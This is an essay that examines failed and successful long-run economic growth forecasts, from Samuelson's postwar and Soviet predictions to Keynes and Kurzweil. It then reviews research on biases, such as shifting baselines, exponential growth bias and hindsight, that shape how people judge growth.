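Paul Samuelson, who had studied under Hansen, applied similar reasoning to the end of the Second World War. When the war ended, more than half of American workers would depend on military orders, and about ten million servicemen would be looking for jobs. In his chapter of *Postwar Economic Problems* (1943), Samuelson warned of "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation" any economy had faced.

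The warning applied only if the war ended within six months and the government again rushed to demobilize, drop price controls and cut its deficit. Samuelson added that he was not predicting this, because he expected the government to act more sensibly. Cafe Hayek's *Keynes vs. Reality* (2011) reprints the warning without that qualification. But even without the conditions, Samuelson's conclusion was gloomy. He wrote that people who predicted a boom might get one, but without the jobs and real income that normally come with prosperity.

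Optimists pointed out that families had gone years without new cars and appliances and had saved money to buy them. Samuelson calculated that industry could meet this demand in 18 months to two years, so the demand could not support lasting prosperity. Optimists also noted that the army had disbanded quickly in 1918 without mass unemployment. Samuelson replied that heavy government spending had continued well after the 1918 armistice, and that the First World War had disrupted the economy much less than the Second.

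Government economists in Washington made similar forecasts in 1945. In *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period*, Sapir (1949), who had worked on one of the forecasts, compared a representative set of them with what happened. The table gives the figures for the first quarter of 1946, in millions of people.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force, including the military | 62.8 | 59.2 |
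| Civilian jobs | 46.5 | 51.3 |
| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Unemployed | 8.1 | 2.7 |

Unemployment is the labour force minus soldiers and people with civilian jobs. The forecasters underestimated civilian employment by less than 10%, but because unemployment is small relative to employment, their unemployment figure was three times too high. Many people also left the labour force.

Demobilization was even faster than the forecasters had expected, and government spending fell further in the year after the war. So the government did much of what Samuelson had warned against, but mass unemployment did not follow. The largest error was in consumer spending, which ran at a yearly rate of $121 billion in early 1946 instead of the forecast $99.5 billion. Rising prices explain only part of the gap. Sapir thought getting the direction wrong was worse than getting the amounts wrong, because the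 forecasters had prepared policymakers for falling prices and weak demand when the real problem was inflation.

Samuelson had sensible reasons for thinking 1945 would differ from 1918, but the result was much the same. He would have forecast more accurately by relying on the precedent he dismissed than on his analysis.

### Myrdal on Asia

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal spent ten years on *Asian Drama*, a three-volume study of poverty that appeared in 1968. *Rethinking Asian Drama* (Nayyar, 2018) describes it as deeply pessimistic. Myrdal argued that low incomes, poor health, old attitudes and weak institutions reinforced one another, so poor countries tended to stay poor. He thought governments could in principle reverse this through planning, but that most of the region had "soft states", which could not stand up to powerful interests. He also assumed that poor countries could not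 expand their exports much or attract foreign capital.

Between 1970 and 2016, Asia's share of world output rose from less than a tenth to three-tenths, and its share of world manufacturing rose from 4% to 41%. Its average income went from less than a sixth of the world average to more than half, and life expectancy increased from 49 to 72 years. These figures exclude Japan.

These figures exaggerate Myrdal's mistake, because they cover countries he did not study. His book was mainly about India, Pakistan and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), with some attention to Southeast Asia. It left out China, Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, where much of the fastest growth took place. India, his main case, grew slowly for another decade or so before speeding up in the 1980s and again in the 1990s. His forecast for India was roughly right at first and then increasingly wrong.

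By leaving out East Asia, Myrdal also left out the best evidence against his forecast. Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore were already growing fast in the 1960s, largely by exporting manufactured goods, which he thought poor countries could not do on a large scale. But Nayyar writes that most observers at the time thought Asia's prospects were dim, and that anyone who predicted what actually happened would have seemed to be fantasizing.

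### Keynes on the next hundred years

John Maynard Keynes looked further ahead than any of them and was much more accurate. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, published in 1930 as the Depression was setting in, he predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a century later, which requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year.

With four years to go, Keynes's forecast looks right. American output per person is about seven times its 1930 level, and Britain's is somewhat more than four times. In *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, DeLong estimates that average productivity worldwide has roughly doubled every thirty years since 1870, which would mean a tenfold rise in a century. That is above Keynes's range, but DeLong calls the measures flawed, and the world figure includes countries that were catching up with richer ones.

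Keynes assumed that technical progress and investment would continue at roughly their earlier pace. He treated the slump as a temporary disturbance, whereas Hansen, eight years later, thought it revealed a lasting change. But Keynes was not always optimistic. O'Rourke counts him among the economists whose discussions led to Hansen's thesis, and Hansen cited a 1937 article in which Keynes worried about a shrinking population.

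Keynes was much less successful at predicting what people would do with the money. He expected them to work perhaps fifteen hours a week and to struggle to fill their free time. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, sees no sign that people have had enough of either goods or leisure. Keynes based his growth forecast on a trend, but his leisure forecast required a change in behaviour, for which he had much less evidence.

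### The Soviet Union overtakes America

Samuelson also made one of the best-known forecasts that overestimated growth. The 1961 edition of his textbook, then the most famous in economics, put Soviet output at about half the American level but growing faster. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), the textbook projected that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States as early as 1984 or perhaps as late as 1997. The accompanying graph showed a range of growth rates for each country, and even the lowest Soviet rate was above the highest American one (Cafe Hayek, 2006).

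The Soviet economy, starting at half the American level, would have had to grow about 2.9 percentage points a year faster than the American one to catch up by 1984, or about 1.9 points faster to catch up by 1997. The 1980 edition moved those dates to 2002 and 2012. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and its economy never came close to the American level.

Campbell McConnell's textbook, a rival to Samuelson's, made similar claims. It put Soviet output in 1963 at half the American level and growing two to three times as fast. Through at least ten editions it reported that the Soviet economy was growing faster, yet the 1990 edition still put Soviet output at half the American level. These statements cannot all be true, because if American output grew by 3% a year and Soviet output by 6%, Soviet output would catch up in 24 years.

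Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, blame the textbooks' overestimates of Soviet growth partly on a diagram called the production possibilities frontier. The curve shows every combination of two kinds of goods, such as guns and butter, that an economy can produce if it wastes nothing. By placing the Soviet Union on its curve, the textbooks assumed that central planning was efficient. That left only the question of how a country divided its output, and since the Soviet Union put a larger share into investment, it seemed to follow that its economy would grow faster.

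Political sympathy is the obvious alternative explanation. Levy and Peart tested it by comparing a handful of textbooks, too few to settle the dispute. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner were further to the left than Samuelson and McConnell, yet they avoided the error because they described Soviet institutions in detail and made more tentative claims. In Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, the economist Bryan Caplan replies that the comparison includes no strongly right-wing authors, and bets that ideology would matter more in a wider sample of economists.

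Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* examines a passage in which DeLong defends the textbook writers' logic. According to DeLong, they knew that Soviet technology and organization were inferior but saw no strong tendency for the gap to widen. If the gap held steady, they reasoned, a country that invested more could gain ground.

But in Solow's model, higher investment raises growth only temporarily, because capital has diminishing returns. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the share of output invested eventually raises output per worker by only about 41%. An economy with half of America's output per worker needs a 100% rise relative to the United States to catch up. Investment alone was therefore very unlikely to close the gap, and a textbook writer could have worked this out in 1961.

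### The world of 2000, seen from 1967

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000* in 1967, after two decades of exceptionally fast growth. For their main projections, they assumed that existing trends would continue without surprises. They thought this would lead the richest countries to a "post-industrial" society in which ordinary people had far more money and free time.

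In one version of that society, people would work only about 1,100 hours a year, with a four-day week and thirteen weeks of holiday. Employed Americans averaged around 1,800 hours in 2000. Growth in the most advanced economies also slowed in the 1970s, so the exceptional postwar decades were a poor guide to the rest of the century.

The book also listed a hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by 2000. These included pocket-sized telephones and home computers that could communicate with the outside world, but also human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

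### Kurzweil's faster growth

Many people expected computers to transform the economy, but Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, was an early exception. Nordhaus quotes Simon's 1965 prediction that computers would "be able to do anything a man can do", along with his view that productivity would keep rising without accelerating much. Nordhaus thinks these two claims are hard to reconcile, since machines that could do everything would probably speed up growth a great deal. But Simon's growth forecast held up for the rest of the century.

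The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected faster growth. He argued that technical progress keeps speeding itself up, and that income growth must eventually accelerate too. He rarely gave growth rates, but he did in a January 2001 version of his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, interprets the passage as predicting American growth of more than 3.5% a year from around 2002.

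Between 2002 and 2024, annual growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also written that recessions would probably be shallow and short, but the one that began at the end of 2007 was the deepest since the Depression. FAI notes that later reprints of the essay leave out the key paragraph on growth.

In a 2024 book, Kurzweil accepted that measured productivity growth had slowed. He argued that output statistics record what people pay, so they miss most of the value of free digital services. By valuing each hour at the minimum wage, he estimated that the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 was worth $287 billion. For all social media, the figure was more than $1 trillion.

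The explanation has some merit, and it resembles DeLong's case for adjusting the long historical series for new kinds of goods. But the amounts are too small to make the forecast right. American output in 2020 was about $21 trillion, so $1 trillion is roughly 5% of it. If all of that value appeared over fifteen years, it would raise annual growth from about 2% to 2.3%, still well short of 3.5%. An hour online is also worth less than the minimum wage to anyone who would not have spent it working.

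### How quickly fast growth fades

The Soviet forecast treated the country's recent growth rate as permanent. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) argues that many of the worst economic forecasts of the previous half-century made the same mistake. Its other examples include the belief in the 1980s that Japan would keep growing faster than everyone else, and the later pessimism about Africa just before many of its economies sped up.

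To measure how persistent growth was, they calculated the growth of output per person in up to 142 countries in each decade from the 1950s and compared it with growth in later decades. A correlation of 1 would mean that earlier growth rates predicted later ones perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were no help in predicting them.

| Starting decade | Correlation with the next decade | With the one after that | With the third |
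|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 0.08 | – |
| 1960s | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 1970s | 0.34 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| 1980s | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| 1990s | 0.24 | – | – |

Even for adjacent decades, earlier growth accounts for only 6% to 13% of the differences in later growth, as measured by the squared correlation.

Unusual results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, a pattern called regression to the mean. Fast growth usually depends partly on temporary circumstances, such as a good government or high export prices, and these seldom all last. Pritchett and Summers found that only about 0.3 of the gap between a country's growth rate and the average persists from one decade to the next. So if the average country grows by 2% a year and another by 6%, the best simple forecast for the faster country's next decade is 2 + 0.3 × 4, or 3.2% a year.

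Slow growth fades even more reliably than fast growth. In separate estimates, countries that grew faster than average kept 44% of their lead in growth rates, while those that grew more slowly kept only 6.5% of their lag. On these figures, past stagnation is an especially weak reason to forecast more of it. Myrdal had better reasons than that, but India's later acceleration fits the pattern.

Professional forecasters expect countries' growth rates to move back toward the average, but not by enough. In its October 2013 forecasts, the International Monetary Fund expected countries to keep 48% of their earlier lead or lag in growth. In a comparable earlier period, they had kept about 26%.

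Pritchett and Summers applied their results to China and India, which many people then expected to keep growing at close to their recent rates. If that happened, the two countries' total output in 2033 would be about $42 trillion higher than if they slowed in the usual way. One version of their method predicted that China's output per person would grow by 5.0% a year from 2013 to 2023, compared with 9.7% if the old rate continued. China's official figures for those years average about 5.6%, so the method was slightly too pessimistic but much closer than extrapolation.

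Extrapolation works for countries that were already growing at an ordinary rate. Danish output per person grew by 1.90% a year between 1890 and 1916. Extending that rate to 2010 gives $23,212 in 1990 prices, close to the actual figure of $23,513. Keynes's forecast succeeded for the same reason. But Denmark is a favourable example, chosen with the knowledge that it stayed rich. Argentina was about as rich as France and Germany in 1890 and later fell far behind.

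These results are a strong reason to doubt that one country's boom will last, but they are much less informative about a new growth wave. They describe how countries' growth rates move around the world average and cannot show whether that average will change. Someone who applied the same rule in 1800 would have expected British growth to fade, as Dutch growth had. Instead, Britain kept growing, and the world average eventually rose to match its growth rate. Pritchett and Summers's data begin in 1950 and include no comparable rise in the average.

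### Why famous errors prove little

People who expect an economic transformation cite economists who failed to foresee earlier ones, while sceptics cite predicted transformations that never arrived. Neither set of examples shows how often each kind of forecast is wrong, because people remember spectacular failures and have no reason to repeat a forecast that next year would be much like this one.

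Suppose experts make 100 forecasts that growth will continue as before, of which 95 come true, and 100 forecasts that it will change dramatically, of which five come true. One writer could fill a chapter with the five failed forecasts of continued growth, and another could fill a chapter with five of the failed forecasts of dramatic change. The chapters would look equally convincing, even though the forecasts that growth would continue as before were right nineteen times as often.

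The rates could also be reversed, and the chapters would look the same. To know which kind of forecast to trust, someone would have to count the successes too.

Successful forecasts are easily forgotten. *Postwar Economic Problems*, the book with Samuelson's warning, also contained a more optimistic estimate of demand by another economist, and the editor told readers to compare the two. One government economist in Washington later said he had predicted very little unemployment after the war, partly because he expected women to leave their jobs and veterans to go to college. The head of a war agency had the memorandum filed with a note calling it too absurd to read. Few people now remember either of these forecasts, while Samuelson's is still famous. Heilbroner and Tarshis also get much less attention for their caution about the Soviet Union than Samuelson gets for his mistake.

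People's politics also affect which forecasting errors they collect. Libertarians had long been amused by Samuelson's Soviet forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution, a blog by two libertarian-leaning economists. A socialist could compile a similar list of confident but failed predictions by free-market economists.

### Counting hits as well as misses

A fairer test scores all the predictions someone made before the results were known. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright did this for the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener predicted. A panel judged that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than 50% in other fields. Computing was easier to forecast because its costs had been falling steadily for decades, which gave forecasters a reliable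 trend to follow.

Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Its report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), used predictions from their nonfiction, where they described what they actually expected. Finding and extracting these took about five weeks of one person's work, which helps explain why such studies are rare. Leech concluded that the writers were neither great nor terrible forecasters.

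Holden Karnofsky discusses the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*. Most of the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead, and often more than 50. Asimov and Clarke each got about half of theirs right, and Heinlein got about 35%. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted things that were far from obvious. In 1964, for instance, Asimov wrote that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books.

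A hit rate means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster can score 100% by making only safe predictions, while one who gets one in five right may be doing very well if each prediction seemed to have a one-in-a-hundred chance. Clarke and Asimov had similar scores, but Karnofsky found Clarke's correct predictions less impressive. Such judgements are partly subjective, and knowing what happened can make a bold prediction look obvious to the scorer.

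The choice of forecasters matters at least as much. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored a different group and judged them much more harshly. The physicist Michio Kaku was right only 3% of the time. Others, such as the designer Buckminster Fuller, had made too few checkable predictions to rate. Luu thought the weak forecasters relied on superficial knowledge of the subject and on the belief that a few technologies would solve every problem. Karnofsky considers it somewhat unfair to judge today's AI forecasts by the science-fiction writers' record, because the writers put much less work into their predictions.

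None of these studies scored forecasts of economic growth, and forecasting technology well does not mean forecasting growth well. Kahn and Wiener were right about most of the computer and telephone innovations on their list, and within a few decades those innovations had changed how people worked and communicated. Yet American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Someone who knew in 1967 exactly which of the hundred innovations would arrive would still have had to estimate how much each would add to output, and could easily have expected far too much.

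## Why people take the growth of their own time as the standard

Hansen expected the stagnation of the 1930s to last, and Kahn and Wiener expected the same of the 1960s boom. Several habits of mind could lead people to treat the conditions around them as the standard. Researchers have mostly studied these habits in other settings, such as fishing, weather, loans and people's own personalities, so applying their findings to economic growth is an extrapolation.

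### Frequent, familiar or proper

A person who calls 2% growth normal may mean that it is frequent, familiar or proper. It is frequent in the richest countries, where income per person has grown at about that rate since the late nineteenth century. But those 150 years are little more than 1% of the time since people began farming. What is familiar depends on where someone has lived. In 2013, people in China were used to growth of nearly 10% a year. Many people also think a healthy economy should grow by 2%, and ask what has gone wrong if it grows by only half a percent.

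People tend to mix these meanings. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. One group guessed the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third gave a "normal" amount. The table shows the mean answers for five of the quantities.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
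| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Books read a year | 10.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. The exceptions included doctors' lateness and books. The averages alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the normal amounts, and adding the ideals raised this only to 96%. Bear and Knobe had also picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ.

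To test whether ideals cause the shift, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool. Participants saw 100 examples of different lengths for one second each, with a grade for how well each one worked. The best length was set at random for each person. Participants then adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal example, and their choices moved toward the best length as well as the average one. People asked to produce an average example showed no such pull, so the grades had not simply distorted their memory of the lengths. But the average and the ideal together explained only 15% of the variation in the answers. In a related test of which lengths people called large, the ideal had no significant effect after 150 participants. Bear and Knobe disclosed that they then recruited more people and found a significant effect.

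None of these questions concerned economic growth. If the finding carries over, people who know the historical average could still consider a higher or lower rate normal, depending on their values. Someone who wants faster growth might consider 3% normal and 2% disappointing, while someone who dreads upheaval might find even 2% rather high.

### Why 2% growth feels like standing still

Someone who earns $50,000 and gets 2% more each year has an extra $1,000 after the first year, or about $19 a week. A promotion, a lost job or a jump in rent can easily matter more. The next table compares this income over 80 years with one that rises by a flat $1,000 every year.

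| Years | Growing by 2% a year | Growing by $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| 10 | $61,000 | $60,000 |
| 20 | $74,000 | $70,000 |
| 40 | $110,000 | $90,000 |
| 60 | $164,000 | $110,000 |
| 80 | $244,000 | $130,000 |

Over a long lifetime, 2% growth multiplies income almost fivefold. But after ten years the two incomes differ by only about $1,000, so even someone who kept careful accounts would struggle to tell them apart.

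People can also experience change very differently under the same growth rate. An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, compares two invented people who each live for 80 years. Thomas Avery, born in rural Georgia in 1865, grows up with mule-drawn ploughs and meals cooked over an open fire. By the time he dies in 1945, there are electric lights, cars, aircraft and atomic bombs. Mary Gonzalez, who lives from 1945 to 2025, sees the arrival of the internet and the beginnings of AI, but has cars, airlines, big corporations and mass media all her life. According to the essay, the structure of daily life changed more deeply during Thomas's lifetime.

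American income per person grew by roughly 2% a year over the whole period. If the essay is right about the two lives, people's sense of how much the world is changing is a poor guide to the growth rate. Someone like Mary might find it hard to believe that growth could transform daily life, even though measured growth in her own era was not unusually slow.

### Baselines that reset with each generation

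In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly published a short essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Relying on anecdotes, he argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural state and measures losses from there. Stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, and the smaller stocks become its baseline. A huge decline over a century can therefore look modest to everyone who lives through part of it.

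Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues tested the idea in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). They interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and their best day's catch of Gulf grouper was up to 25 times as large. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had once been common there.

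Some of the difference in catches may arise simply because someone who has fished for fifty years has had more chances of an exceptional day than someone who has fished for five. Old people may also remember the past as better than it was. *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth and colleagues, 2009) argued that a convincing test needs independent evidence of a real change, as well as perceptions that fit it.

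People could lose track of living standards in the same way, although these have risen instead of fallen. At 2% a year, income grows by 81% in thirty years. Children grow up with comforts their parents lacked at the same age, and see them as ordinary. Economists, however, can look up what happened before they were born, which the young fishers could not easily do. Hansen knew the nineteenth-century record well and still thought the conditions behind it had ended, so generational forgetting cannot explain his mistake.

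Pauly's scientists also misjudged a level, the size of a fish stock. People who take the growth of their own time as the standard have to rely on their experience of a rate of change. The closest evidence for this comes from inflation. In *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (2016), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used 57 years of American survey data to compare the inflation people expected with the inflation they had lived through. People gave extra weight to inflation during their own lifetimes. The young had fewer years of experience and reacted more strongly to recent changes, so young and old disagreed considerably during the volatile 1970s. Growth may work differently, because people see inflation in shop prices every week but cannot see national output as directly.

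### Baselines that reset within a few years

People's sense of what is normal can shift much faster than one generation replaces another. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzes 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It compares the number of posts about the weather in each county and week with local temperatures over the previous 15 years.

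People posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and season. In cold parts of the year, they at first commented more when a week was 3°C colder than the same week in the 1980s. After more than five straight years of such cold in their county, they no longer did. The results fit the idea that people compare the weather with that of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier.

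People had apparently stopped remarking on extreme temperatures that continued to make them unhappy. To check whether people no longer minded the cold, for example because they had bought warmer clothes, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years.

Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to climate projections with high emissions. Temperatures in these projections rise steeply throughout the century, yet people would find the weather cooler than expected in about one year in four.

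The evidence for hot weather is weaker. It comes from a smaller sample of humid places, and the effect becomes smaller and very uncertain when less humid places are included. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* also notes that the study does not show whether the change affects people's beliefs about the climate, which depend heavily on things like their politics. Someone may stop posting about cold winters because they are no longer news, but still know that winters used to be milder.

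Suppose people compare their income with what it was five years earlier. At 2% annual growth, they are always about 10% above that baseline, and they never notice the sevenfold rise over a century. At 30% growth, their income would be 3.7 times the baseline. A fast-moving baseline makes slow growth hard to see but would leave explosive growth obvious. This may help explain why, before 1800, few people noticed productivity rising by 2% a decade. It would not keep people from noticing an AI boom once one was under way, though it might affect what they expect beforehand.

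### Underestimating compound growth

In the classic 1975 experiment on compound growth, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers that rose exponentially and asked what a later number would be. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one such study, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

A follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes a simple model of these errors. If a quantity is multiplied by e^b at each step, people continue the series as if the multiplier were

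α × e^(βb)

Here α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. When a quantity doubles at every step, b is 0.69, so people usually project growth of at most about 15% per step. After ten more steps, the quantity is 1,024 times as large, but people expect it to be about four times as large.

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls a much-cited early study of this bias "seriously flawed" and says the case is a reminder of how easily researchers themselves make the same mistake, but many other experiments have also found the bias. In one, reported in *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how many people would have a disease after 30 days if just under a thousand had it now. Some were given the daily growth rate and others the doubling time.

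| What participants learned | Median answer | Correct answer | Share of participants with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
| Grows 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |

People did much better with doubling times, and the median answer for the slower disease was even slightly too high. Economists usually report growth as a yearly percentage, the format that produced the larger errors.

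One likely cause is that people are used to linear growth. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives the example of a bath, which uses twice as much water if the tap runs for twice as long. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy, as economic data always are.

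Much of the error disappears when people see the same information in another form. Timmers and Wagenaar reduced it considerably in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* by showing people shrinking quantities, such as land per person instead of people per hectare. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, people badly underestimated the spread of a disease on ordinary graphs but came close to the right answer when the vertical axis was logarithmic, so that equal distances stood for equal multiples. Another pandemic study, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, changed people's estimates by reminding them that cases were doubling every three days.

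Low answers may also be partly reasonable, because most exponential growth eventually slows. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a new product runs out of customers. World population growth slowed too. Experimenters who ask people to continue a series count only steady exponential growth as correct, but participants may be drawing on their experience of how such growth usually turns out.

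Loans avoid this problem, because a contract fixes the interest. Stango and Zinman's *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* found that when repayments imply a 50% annual interest rate, the typical consumer underestimates the rate by about thirty percentage points. Their later paper, *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), found that households with a stronger bias borrow more and save less, even after allowing for many other differences. Few people seem to know they have this bias. Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (2017) found in the laboratory that people overrated both their answers to questions about compounding and their ability to get the answers from a spreadsheet.

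This bias explains why people underestimate the effect of steady growth, but not why they expect growth to be steady. Someone who expects income to rise by the same amount each year is expecting the growth rate to fall. In the earlier table, the yearly increase of $1,000 is 2% of income at first but only 0.8% after 80 years. The bias also doesn't explain the errors of professional forecasters, who can compound growth rates correctly. Samuelson's Soviet forecasts failed because he assumed the wrong rates.

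### The belief that the big changes are over

People seem to underestimate how much they themselves will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reported this from studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants described how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play now.

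The comparison is between predictions and memories, and the memories could be wrong. Quoidbach and colleagues therefore looked at a separate survey that had tested the same Americans' personalities about ten years apart. The measured changes were larger than the predicted ones, which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from the predictions. But some of the measured change may not be real, because people answer the same questionnaire somewhat differently on different days.

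The effect may also be less of an illusion than the title suggests. If a woman is sure that her taste in music will change but doesn't know how, her current favourite band is still her best guess at her favourite in ten years. Similarly, an economist who predicts 2% growth for the 2040s may think that faster and slower growth are both quite possible, and have no reason to favour one over the other.

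A single number can therefore leave out a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of 30% growth. The most likely rate and the median are both 2%, but the average is 4.8%. Someone who heard only the 2% figure would conclude that the forecaster expected the future to look like the present.

### How hindsight makes past upheavals look expected

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judge how likely each of four endings had been. Readers who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British won gave it 57%. Groups given a false ending, such as a Gurkha victory, also rated that ending as more likely than the uninformed group did.

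It is sensible to think better of an army's chances after learning that it won. But in a second experiment Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still couldn't ignore it. Chen, Feldman and colleagues replicated the effect in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021). Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), found that the effect was small on average.

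The same bias can distort judgements about the Industrial Revolution. In 1776, Adam Smith knew of plenty of other developments that later came to nothing. People who know how it turned out may overestimate how obvious it was then that coal and Watt's engine would be important.

Hindsight could then make people too confident about their own time. If the early signs of the Industrial Revolution seem clear now, people may assume that the next one would be just as clear, and take the absence of such signs as proof that nothing is coming. Hindsight could also lead people who expect a transformation to overrate vague signs of one, because they remember which early steam engines mattered and forget the inventions that failed. Both effects are guesses, because Fischhoff's readers judged an obscure war rather than economic history.

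### Tests with economic growth itself

Very few experiments have directly tested how people judge long-run growth. The best example is *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009). In its four experiments, laypeople and experts estimated how much an economy would grow in total at a given annual rate. Both groups clearly underestimated the total when growth was above 1% a year, although experts did so less. Paying people for accuracy didn't improve their estimates, but describing the problem as a financial investment helped slightly.

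The economist Bryan Caplan quotes some of the numbers in Econlib's *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*. The correct answer to one question was 238.64%, the total increase from 5% annual growth over 25 years. About 90% of participants gave a lower figure, and only 10% to 15% answered between half and twice the correct one. These shares imply that roughly three-quarters answered below 119%. Simply adding 5% twenty-five times gives 125%, so ignoring compounding cannot fully explain most participants' errors. In his earlier thesis, *How Economic Laypeople Perceive Economic Growth and Inflation* (2008), Christandl attributes them to various unsuitable methods of calculation.

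Caplan has long argued that non-economists are too pessimistic about the economy, and the results fit his view. But he wonders whether people would have made the same mistake about algae. If so, the experiments show that people are bad at arithmetic and reveal little about their view of the economy. People did slightly better in the investment version, which suggests that the subject matters a little, but the arithmetic seems to matter much more.

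In three large experiments, Kaiser found that most people underestimated how much inequality would increase as the economy grew. These beliefs had no effect on how much redistribution people wanted. That depended on whether they knew redistribution would cost them money. A mistaken view of the economic future therefore does not necessarily change what people want from government.

Christandl and Fetchenhauer's experiments gave participants a growth rate in the question, so the results cannot show whether people expect growth to stay at the rate they have known. Researchers could test this by asking people from countries with different growth histories to forecast the same unfamiliar economy. If experience sets the standard, people from fast-growing countries should give higher forecasts, even with identical information. Until someone does this, the claim that people take the growth of their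 own era as the standard rests on historical examples and analogies with inflation, weather and fish.

### People who work amid fast change

A standard drawn from recent experience can also be too high. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) in which people watched a series of random numbers and forecast the next ones. As with countries' growth rates, only part of a departure from the average carried over to the next value. If the true share is 20%, the best forecast after a value 10 points above average is 2 points above, but someone who thinks the share is 60% will forecast 6 above. Participants consistently overestimated the share, and their error was greatest when the true share was lowest. Their long-term forecasts were more biased than their short-term ones, and further information about how the series behaved made no difference.

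This resembles the International Monetary Fund's overestimate of how long countries' fast or slow growth would last. It also seems to contradict the experiments on compounding, in which people expected too little growth. Both findings can be true because people tend to underestimate growth that continues steadily and overestimate how long a temporary spurt will last. We can't tell which mistake someone is making about AI without knowing whether its present growth will last, which is what forecasters are trying to predict.

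Asking a language model may not avoid the problem. *Behavioral Economics of AI* gave the same tasks to several models, and the smaller ones made the same error as people. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made largely rational short-term forecasts, but their long-term forecasts showed human-like biases. Much more capable models have since replaced all three.

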